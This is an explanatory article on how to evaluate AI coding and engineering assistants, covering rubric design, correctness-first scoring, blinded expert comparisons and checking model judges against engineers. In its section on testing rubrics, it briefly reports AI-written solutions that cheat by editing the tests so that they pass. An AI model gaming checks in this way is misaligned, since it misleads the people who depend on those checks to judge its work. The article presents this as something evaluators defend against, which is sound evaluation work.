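An overall score is quick to give and can reflect things the rubric's writer forgot, but it doesn't show why an answer lost marks. On the 7-point scale that Nvidia's raters used for ChipNeMo, a 4 could mean that an answer was correct but too short, or well written but partly wrong.

Overall verdicts are easier to interpret when they correspond to a real decision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But such verdicts are unreliable near the borderline. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the already merged human patches, yet rated those patches on average about 90% of the way to being acceptable. They could see that the patches were close to acceptable, but were much less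 consistent in deciding whether to accept them.

A scale with described levels gives graders more guidance, provided they can tell the levels apart. *SmellBench* (2026), a suite of tasks in tidying up existing code, rates code quality on a ten-point scale. Code with "multiple readability concerns" scores 4 or 5, and code with "some naming or structural issues" scores 6 or 7. A grader could easily think both descriptions fit the same code. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses only three levels: 0 for a problem serious enough to block merging, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for clearly good work. It reports separately whether the code does what the user required. Three levels hide smaller differences in quality, but they should be easier to apply because maintainers choose between 0 and 1 every day when they decide whether to merge code.

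In *L2-Bench* (2026), a suite for language teaching, the experts' ratings did not agree strongly, partly because some experts consistently marked higher than others. Such differences between graders are another reason to have the same people grade both systems.

Yes-or-no items written for one task leave less room for such habits, and they show exactly where an answer fell short. Their main drawback is that someone has to write a separate list for every bug. They also don't record degrees, so they work poorly for judging readability. A sensible rubric for technical work uses yes-or-no items for facts and actions and a three-level scale for clarity. The grader can add an overall verdict at the end. If that verdict often contradicts the items, the rubric is probably missing something.

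### How often experts agree on yes-or-no items

The best evidence on how often experts agree when applying a rubric comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's suite of health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical suite with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

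The physicians' agreement is less impressive than it sounds. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who gave that mark at random 77% of the time would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed only about a third less often than that.

The particular case or chance accounted for 81.8% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

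Physicians often disagreed about borderline answers but rarely about clearly good ones. This is partly arithmetic, because physicians can't have disagreed about an answer they all passed. But the pattern was weaker, not absent, when the researchers estimated an answer's quality without using the marks for the case in question.

Missing context and ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. For bug triage, this suggests giving graders the log, the tool version and the state of the design. The benefit may be modest, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

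Precise wording seemed to help even less. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but wording explained barely 1% of the disagreement. However, the study used 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Items written for a single bug, such as "names the missing reset", might produce better agreement, but these data can't show that.

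### Checking a rubric for gaps

Graders can agree perfectly on a rubric that leaves out something important. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a suite of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 rubric criteria. They looked for errors, unclear wording, missing criteria and valid solutions that would have lost marks under a rubric. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria reviewed.

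Letting a language model write the whole rubric saves time but seems to lower the rubric's quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study, RubricBench, in which judges became about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones. A compromise is to let a model write the first draft. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts turned such drafts into lists of mostly 15 to 40 items per task and gave each item a weight from 1 to 10. A second expert reviewed each list, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks.

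Writing and reviewing rubrics takes a lot of expert time, so rubric suites tend to be small. *ProfBench* (2025) has 7,347 human marks but only 80 tasks, in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. A chip company that wanted ten rubric items for each of 40 bug reports would have to write and review 400.

The company can test these items before using them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) mixes real criteria with generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field, then has a model, acting as a panel of experts, rate the relevance of each. Engineers could add "is well organised" and an item from a different bug to their list, then ask reviewers to rate every item in the same way. If the added items are rated as relevant as the real ones, the real ones are too vague.

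A rubric's scores don't show whether the rubric is any good. *RubricCraft* (2026) recommends checking whether a rubric's verdicts agree with human ones, whether it distinguishes better answers from worse ones, and whether it gives the same answer the same mark twice. It also warns that a wider gap between scores doesn't necessarily mean better grading. A rubric that rewarded word count, for example, could clearly separate two systems without measuring the quality of their answers.

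The most direct way to test a rubric is to score answers already known to be right or wrong, as with an automatic check. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks with rubrics made up mostly of automatic checks. For 35 tasks, they confirmed that the rubric accepted a valid solution that differed from the reference. For 30, they confirmed that it rejected a solution that cheated, for example by editing the tests. For triage, the evaluator can write a short correct note and a polished wrong one, and see which scores higher.

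The rubric should then stay fixed, like the other conditions of the comparison. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* finalises the quality rubric before scoring any solution, including the reference solution, and does not allow anyone to rewrite it because of a score.

### How a wrong note can win on points

Suppose a queue in a chip design outputs old data after a restart. The queue uses a counter to track which entry to read next. A change made yesterday removed the command that resets this counter, so after a restart the counter keeps its old value and the queue reads the wrong entry.

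One assistant writes a polished note in which it attributes the error to data passing between two parts of the chip with different clocks, a common source of such errors. It explains the theory, uses the log to rule out a fault in writing the data, and gives a command that reproduces the failure. It recommends adding synchronising circuits and warns that they will cause a delay. The other assistant writes only that yesterday's change removed the read counter's reset and that the reset should be put back.

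A grader marks both notes from 1 to 5 on general criteria for correctness, depth and practicality, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Criterion | Weight | Polished, wrong cause | Terse, right cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Depth | 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Practicality | 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The polished note's total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.4, and the terse note's is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.2. The wrong note scores higher, even though correctness has the largest weight. An engineer who followed it would add unnecessary circuits and still have the bug.

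Giving correctness more weight only partly solves the problem. If correctness has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the polished note scores w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 4w and the terse one scores 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w. The terse note wins once w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). But if it had scored 1 for both depth and practicality, w would have to be above 0.5. Any weight high enough to protect every correct answer leaves the other criteria with little effect on the score.

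Items written for this particular bug work better. Here each criterion's weight is divided equally among its items.

| Item | Polished note | Terse note |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: names the missing reset as the cause | No | Yes |
| Depth: explains that the counter keeps its old value, so the queue reads the wrong entry | No | No |
| Depth: identifies the change that introduced the bug | No | Yes |
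| Depth: uses the log to rule out another cause | Yes | No |
| Practicality: gives a command that reproduces the failure on the installed simulator | Yes | No |
| Practicality: states a risk of the proposed fix | Yes | No |
| Practicality: names a next step | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 40% | 60% |

The terse note now wins 60% to 40%, mainly because explaining the wrong cause no longer counts as depth. But if the terse note hadn't mentioned yesterday's change and the next step, the two notes would have tied at 40%.

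### Correctness first, and what to do with partly right work

Under a correctness-first rule, an answer that fails the correctness check cannot win on other criteria, so the polished note in the example loses whatever the weights are. Depth and practicality decide only between answers that pass.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes some current suites in which missing one requirement can fail the whole answer. In FrontierCode 2.0, a code change scores zero if it fails any blocking check. In GDP.pdf, an answer about a long document passes only if it meets every criterion. AA-Briefcase instead combines task success, quality of analysis and presentation in one rating, so a buyer who cares mainly about correct work should look for the task success score on its own.

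Such rules give no credit for partly right work. A triage note that names the faulty queue but gives the wrong counter as the cause could still save an engineer hours. Strict rules also make weaker systems hard to tell apart. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the seven models earned full marks on only 1.0 to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly better than the other three.

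Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore combined partial credit with two kinds of limit. A "gate" is a condition an engineer would never compromise on, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. A "blocker" is an essential part of the task.

- If a run fails a gate, it scores 0.
- If it fails a blocker, its score is the smaller of its weighted total and a fixed cap, for example 60%.
- Otherwise, its score is its weighted total.

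The cap for runs that miss something essential has to be below the lowest score a run with all the essentials can get. With a cap of 60%, a run that misses something essential can still beat one that has all the essentials but scores 50%. In the triage example, a note with the right cause scores at least 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.6, so a cap of 2.5 keeps every note with the wrong cause below it.

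Blockers lowered the score of 7.8% of runs, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, lost the most points (3.7), because a run that does well on everything else has more points to lose. With the lost points added back, the top four models would keep their places, but Grok 4.6 would rise from last place to fifth, with 35.1%, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max on 34.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 33.6%. The paper's claim that the ranking would be the same without these rules is therefore true only of the top four. The other three models were too close to separate, so the rules did not change any conclusion that the data could support.

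Grading errors by severity is a simpler way to give partial credit. *OfficeTown* defines a critical failure as one that makes the work essentially unusable, and a major failure as one that substantially affects its purpose or usefulness. In triage, blaming the wrong part of the chip could be critical, and finding the right queue but the wrong counter could be major. The evaluator then ranks answers by their worst error and uses rubric points only to break ties, so a partly right answer ranks above a wrong one but below a correct one.

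Severity grades can also show progress that doesn't appear in a pass rate. METR's maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But far fewer of the newer model's patches failed the automatic tests, and many more had only style problems. A buyer would much rather receive patches with only style problems, because they usually take less work to fix.

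Under this system, moving one error from "major" to "critical" can reverse a result. Engineers should therefore list examples of each grade before they see any answers, and two of them should independently grade the severity of every error.

### Measuring whether an answer is practical

A rubric records whether an answer looks practical to a grader. An evaluator can also measure practicality by giving the answer to an engineer and recording how many edits it needs and how long the engineer takes to reach a working result. The polished note in the example would have scored 5 for practicality, but the engineer would have lost a day using it. Time is usually a better measure than the number of edits, because a one-line correction may take hours to find.

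The best-known evidence that people misjudge the time they save is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

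Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had reported the time for each task themselves, and those reports were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown even though their overall impression was wrong. A survey at the end would therefore have wrongly indicated that AI saved time.

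Developers were probably slower with AI partly because they had to check its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues also point to the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them, and caution that AI might speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects.

The result is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

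METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Time was also hard to measure when developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Asking people directly gives much larger figures. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts the gain is that large.

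These trials compared working with AI to working without it. A buyer choosing between two assistants can use a design that avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same model-training program. The study randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4). Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back a task. Because this was a pilot with a single task, the design is more useful to a buyer than the speed figure.

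A chip company could randomly assign its engineers to the specialised assistant or the general model and measure how long they take to produce a script that passes its check. The time should include writing prompts, waiting, reading and fixing. The company also has to decide in advance how to count unfinished tasks. If it leaves them out, an assistant whose users give up on the hardest tasks will seem faster than it is. It is fairer to report the share of tasks finished within the time limit alongside the engineers' times.

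Other people's time matters as well as that of the engineer who uses the assistant. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 companies and found that AI agents made programmers more productive. But after companies adopted them, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues for following AI-written code after a project accepts it, to see how long it lasts and how much maintenance it needs. For a script that a team plans to keep, the evaluator could count the repairs it needs in its first three months.

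## Blinded pairwise judging by experts

In blinded pairwise judging, an engineer sees two answers to the same task, doesn't know which system wrote which, and picks the better one. This helps a buyer who has to choose an assistant now and can't spend three months counting a script's repairs. It suits triage notes, explanations and verification plans, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. The correctness-first rule still applies, so automatic checks should come first.

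### The procedure

1. Choose graders who do this kind of work themselves and had no part in building or buying either assistant. Record which of them already use the specialised one.
2. Remove system names and product marks from the text, the file names and the document properties.
3. Put both answers in the same font, layout and file type.
4. Randomise which answer appears on the left, so that position bias doesn't favour one system, and randomise the order of the tasks.
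5. Decide before the first comparison whether graders may call a tie and how ties will count.
6. Ask for a one-sentence reason for each choice, and ask separately whether each answer is good enough to use.
7. Have at least three graders judge each pair without discussing it.
8. After the last pair, ask the graders which system they think wrote what, and what gave it away.

The first step matters because graders who know the topic less well may defer to a model that sounds confident. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts mark irrelevant passages in research reports, then showed them where a language model's judgements differed from theirs. Experts working on questions near their field adopted the model's judgements more often than experts working on questions they had written about their own specialities. An engineer who rarely does timing analysis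 may similarly trust whichever timing script comes with the more confident explanation.

### What GDPval cost and what it measured

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, shows how much expert time this method takes when the tasks are long. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into tasks, each with a finished answer such as a report or spreadsheet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

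Seven models each produced three answers to each of the 220 published tasks. Three experts from the relevant occupation compared each answer with a human professional's, without knowing which was which, and explained their choices. Each model therefore required 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took roughly a working year of one person's time. Because the comparisons cover only 220 tasks, they provide less evidence than 1,980 independent comparisons would. At the same pace, a chip company that had three engineers compare two assistants on 40 tasks would need about 120 hours of their time in total.

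Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have replaced all seven that were tested, but the experts' reasons for their choices are still useful. Claude stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5, which ranked lower overall, stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Appearance matters little in a triage note, though it may matter a lot in a client's slides, so evaluators in engineering should ask experts which answer is more accurate as well as which is better.

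GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a general prompt to check its work, inspect its documents as images and avoid unnecessary words. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but the researchers also improved the harness, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase. A vendor could gain as much by tuning its prompt for appearance, without making its assistant any better at engineering.

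GDPval leaves out work that needs proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Chip design needs both, so a chip company can use the method but can't rely on GDPval's scores to predict its own results.

### Should both answers be rewritten in one style?

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content of the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models anyway. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

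Replacing "Grok" with "the assistant" or standardising dashes and fonts does no harm. But if an editor or another language model rewrites both answers in one style, the rewrite may clarify a confusing explanation, drop a warning or even correct a mistake. The graders would then be judging the editor's work as well as the assistant's.

A change of format can hurt one system more than another. Hwang and colleagues converted reports from six research assistants into one format to hide their origins. Experts consistently ranked the reports from one assistant, Elicit, lower than the automatic scores did. The researchers suspect the conversion was partly to blame, because it departed from the presentation Elicit's makers intended.

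Disguising the style may not hide the source either. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), researchers collected the clues that frequent ChatGPT users look for and told the model o1-Pro to avoid them when writing articles. As a group, these users still recognised the articles as AI-written.

The evaluator should therefore standardise only what carries no information, and leave the wording, order and length unchanged. For scripts, an automatic formatter can standardise the spacing without changing what the code does. Comments should stay, since an engineer will rely on them later.

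Citations make blinding harder, because a specialised assistant may cite the company's manuals in a recognisable way, but engineers need the citations to check its answer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a study that OpenEvidence helped to run. They randomly assigned about two thirds of the physicians grading the answers to see only the text and the rest to see citations too. OpenEvidence's assistant came out ahead in both groups, so recognisable citations probably did not decide the result.

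The evaluator can also reduce differences in length and formatting before the systems write, by giving both the same word limit and asking for plain paragraphs. Each system is then still responsible for its own answer, but the judges don't see how the assistant would normally write.

### Testing whether the blinding held

Many people are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on this question, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human-written ones. But an engineer who has used the specialised assistant every day for a year may recognise its answers, so the evaluator can't assume that blinding worked.

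With two systems, graders who guess at random which one wrote an answer will be right about half the time. A higher figure may mean that they recognised the systems, but it doesn't prove it. Graders who expect the specialised assistant to be better may guess that it wrote whichever answer they preferred. If they all do this and it wins 70% of the pairs, their guesses will be right 70% of the time.

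For the same reason, comparing win rates on correct and incorrect guesses is misleading. In this example, the specialised assistant would have won every pair on which the graders guessed correctly and none of the others, even though nobody recognised it. The clues that graders cite are more useful than their guesses. Some clues, such as "it found the cause", are judgements of quality, but others, such as "it always ends with a checklist", reveal which assistant wrote the answer. The evaluator can recalculate the win rate without the answers that contain these revealing features to see whether the result changes.

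Another check is to compare graders who use the specialised assistant with those who don't. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin than among those with one. Users may have recognised its answers or grown used to their style. Alternatively, physicians who dislike such answers may never sign up, in which case the smaller lead reflects a real difference in taste.

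The effect of a name can also be measured directly. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers compared literary texts written by a person and by GPT-4, with labels that were absent, correct or swapped. A chip company could do the same with a separate group of engineers. If the specialised assistant's answers won 60% of comparisons under its own name and 45% under the general model's name, the change of name would have lowered their win rate by 15 percentage points.

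### Ties and pairs of bad answers

The treatment of ties can greatly change a win rate. When Feng and colleagues' physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%. In the other 40.3%, they considered the two about equal. The same judgements give three different win rates for OpenEvidence:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
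|---|---|---|
| A tie is not a win | 45.0 / 100 | 45% |
| A tie is half a win | (45.0 + 40.3 / 2) / 100 | 65% |
| Leave ties out | 45.0 / (45.0 + 14.7) | 75% |

A buyer who saw only the last figure would not know that physicians found no difference in two out of five cases. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately is clearest.

Some evaluators forbid ties, which forces a preference from every comparison. If two answers are equal, the choices should split about evenly over many graders, but with only three graders, a few arbitrary choices can look like a preference. A small company should probably allow ties and have graders say whether both answers were good or both were bad.

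A win rate alone can't show that both systems are poor. Suppose engineers compare the two systems' notes on 50 bug reports and prefer the specialised assistant's note 35 times, a win rate of 70%. They also find that only 12 of its notes are good enough to use, against 9 of the general model's. The specialised assistant is better, but it still fails on 38 of the 50 reports, so their company may not want either system.

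A losing answer can also be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing answers. The experts rated them "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time, better than the professional's answer 23% of the time, and acceptable but weaker the remaining 48% or so. A company that wanted cheap first drafts might be happy with the acceptable ones.

### When choosing works better than rating

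Graders can rank two answers without agreeing on what a 4 out of 5 means, so strict and lenient graders can still reach the same verdict. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* by having the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by choosing between pairs and by giving marks from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.80 for the choices and 0.70 for the marks. But the choices could not show how good the top painting was, so the researchers used marks on which the experts agreed to set the quality scale.

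The evidence from professional writing is less clear than it looks. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared some answers in pairs and scored others with a rubric. The pairwise choices favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. Pairwise comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and rubric scoring took 4.7.

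However, the better answers were usually longer. After reversing the lengths in 300 further comparisons, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. If that share applies to all the pairs, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points of accuracy above chance. Without those points, accuracy would be about 56%, little better than the rubric's. The researchers note that a good legal answer may need to be longer, so not all of this is bias. But lawyers may be able to choose quickly partly because length is easy to see.

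Pairwise choice is most useful when both answers are acceptable and experts find it hard to write down what makes one better. It is a poor way to find errors such as a wrong signal name or a missing reset, which every grader would look for if a rubric listed them. It is also better for ranking systems than for judging individual answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method may help explain why their result differs from that of the *Nature Medicine* study, in which clinicians rated each answer separately, but the two studies also used different questions and graders.

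### Law professors judging their colleagues and two assistants

A Stanford study may be the most useful template for a technical company. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions that students typically ask, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible.

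NotebookLM and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions. NotebookLM is a Google product that largely relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro but retrieves passages from documents, in this case the textbook. NotebookLM was therefore the specialised assistant and Gemini its base model, although Google had also tuned Gemini for teaching.

The researchers told both systems to write about as much as the professors did, ideally around 90 words. They standardised the typography but kept phrases such as "great question", which professors used too. The professors then made 2,918 blinded comparisons, each time choosing which of two answers they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag one or both answers as harmful to learning.

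Gemini beat the professors in 75.9% of comparisons and NotebookLM beat them in 74.8%. Judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The direct comparison between the two systems is more relevant to a buyer, and it showed no benefit from giving NotebookLM access to the course textbook. NotebookLM won only 40.4% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42.1% on questions that the textbook could answer.

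Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training had already covered basic contract law, or that long extracts from the textbook distracted NotebookLM. The first explanation would not apply to a company's private manuals. The professors' answers were also fairly easy to beat, since they had written them quickly and mostly from memory. Salinas and colleagues don't report testing whether the professors could tell which answers were AI-written.

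A chip company could copy most of this design. Its engineers would submit questions that colleagues often ask them, answer some of one another's, and then judge a mixture of colleagues' and assistants' answers. The human answers would show whether either assistant is as good as asking a colleague. Short answers also make the test practical. In the researchers' pilot, each choice took about 45 seconds on average, compared with over an hour for GDPval. But engineers would need more time, and the results of the automatic checks, to find a subtle error in a script or a verification plan.

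### How often experts agree

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study counts agreement differently.

| Study | Agreement | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | Same choice, with half credit when only one grader called a tie |
| Feng and colleagues | 74–77% | Within one step on a five-step scale |
| Salinas and colleagues | about 65–77%, by type of question | Same choice, no ties allowed |
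| Yang and colleagues | 66% | Same choice as most other graders, no ties allowed |
| Hwang and colleagues | 55% | Same choice, with no credit when only one grader called a tie |

Hwang and colleagues say that their figure rises from 55% to 82.9% with half credit for such ties. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. They probably gave full credit. Either way, changing only the rule for ties raised the figure by almost 28 points.

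Some agreement also happens by chance. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study agreed about three quarters of the time. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five criteria, and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

Some of the law professors' agreement could be due to chance. If two professors each picked Gemini over a colleague 75.9% of the time without reading either answer, they would agree in about 63% of cases (0.759² + 0.241²). The real professors agreed about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases, which is hardly more, and about 77% of the time on policy questions, which is better evidence of a shared standard. They also clearly distinguished between colleagues, whose win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%.

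Using several graders reduces the effect of this disagreement. If each grader independently picks the better answer with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², since they are either both right or both wrong. GDPval's 71% agreement implies that q is about 82%, ignoring ties. A majority of three graders is then right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92%. But if all three tend to favour long or expert-sounding answers, a majority vote will not correct that bias.

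Good graders can disagree when two answers are about equally good. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed more when the systems differed clearly in quality. Graders may also disagree because one of them noticed something the others missed, so an experienced engineer should read the reasons for every split vote. If one of the three graders has found a real error, the other two votes should not outweigh it.

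## Using a language model as the judge

Few companies can afford to have three engineers judge every pair of answers. A model judge is much cheaper. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that five models from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons of short answers and took about three to six seconds per comparison. An evaluator can have engineers judge a sample of the pairs and leave the rest to a model, provided the model's verdicts on the sample are close enough to the engineers'.

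### What to give the judge

The judge needs the task, the criteria and the answers, with the systems' names removed. He et al. treat a reference answer as optional, and many of the judges they describe work without one. For technical work, the evaluator should include one whenever it exists. For example, when comparing the two notes about the queue that outputs old data after a restart, a judge given the confirmed cause only has to check which note names the missing reset. Otherwise it has to diagnose the bug itself to see that the polished note is wrong.

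Giving the judge tool output helps in a similar way. For a script, the evaluator can include the list of nets the script produced in the sandbox. For assertions, the evaluator can include the formal tool's report and the number of planted bugs the assertions caught. Without this output, the judge has to predict what the code would do just by reading it.

A reference answer can also mislead the judge. In the iScript study, the judge rejected three working scripts that used different commands from the reference. The judge's instructions should state that other solutions may be correct, and including the results of running each script will help the judge to recognise them.

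When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the better of two answers, some verdicts turned against it. Distrusting an invented source is reasonable, but a judge that can't open a company manual can't distinguish real citations to it from false ones. The evaluator should therefore give the judge the cited passages.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI systems' work on the 220 public GDPval tasks with that of human professionals. The model received the task, the rubric, evidence from the source files and both answers with identifying marks removed. It could choose either answer or a tie, and the researchers balanced which answer appeared first.

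### Judging each pair in both orders

Judging each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time, is safer than asking the judge to ignore the order, which doesn't reliably remove position bias. An answer wins if the judge picks it both times, and the pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes.

A judge may change its verdict by chance when it receives the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted these chance changes from the changes that followed a swap in order. For example, if a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 8% after a plain repeat, order accounts for 4 percentage points. On this measure, order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026.

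Swapping the order of the answers is still worthwhile. In another test, listed in Doroshenko's April 2026 newsletter, even the best of 27 models changed 19.8% of its verdicts when the order changed. That figure includes changes due to chance, and the pairs may have been harder to tell apart. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option. Irrelevant changes to a prompt mostly altered verdicts these judges had been unsure about, and such close calls will be common when both assistants are good.

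### Checking the judge against engineers

Suppose an evaluator has 600 pairs. Engineers judge 120 of them, drawn at random from each kind of task, without seeing the model's verdicts. The evaluator uses 40 of these to improve the judge's instructions and the other 80 to test the final version. If the evaluator used all 120 for both, the instructions might fit those pairs unusually well, making the judge look better than it is.

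The evaluator should compare how often the judge agrees with the engineers with how often the engineers agree with one another on the same pairs. A judge that agrees with an engineer 72% of the time is doing well if two engineers agree 75% of the time, and badly if they agree 95%. The direction of the disagreements also matters. Twenty disagreements in 100 pairs are less worrying if the judge favours each system in ten of them than if it favours the specialised assistant in eighteen.

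The judge needs a separate check for each kind of task, because one that is reliable on scripts may be poor at triage. Published evidence won't replace these checks, because it covers some tasks thinly. Of the 42 studies that He and colleagues reviewed, 27 used model judges on generated code, three on tests and only one on bug reports.

A buyer choosing between two systems needs a judge that ranks them correctly, so matching the engineers' average marks isn't enough. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared model judges with a human panel on research proposals. Some judges gave marks close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently, including on correctness.

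If the judge fails the check on one kind of task, engineers have to judge the pairs of answers for that kind of task themselves. The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the judge's model.

### How 13 judges compared with developers

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, March 2026) uses TRACE, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, to measure how well 13 model judges predict which code developers prefer. It tests them on 500 developer choices from each of three kinds of work. In code completion, the developer inserts one of two continuations of a program offered by the editor. In chat, the developer chooses between two replies, and in instructed editing, between two changes to a selected piece of code.

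Seven of the judges were general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four had extra training for judging, and two were reward models, which give each answer a separate score. The best judge for each kind of work agreed with the developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance.

Those figures cover only pairs on which the judge kept its verdict after a swap. On completions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68% on such pairs and 56% overall. The percentages imply that it kept its verdict on 408 of the 500 pairs and matched the developer on 278 of those. The overall score counts the 92 pairs on which its verdict changed as wrong. Claude's 56% is well above chance, because a judge that guessed would keep its verdict half the time and be right in half of those cases, for a score of 25%.

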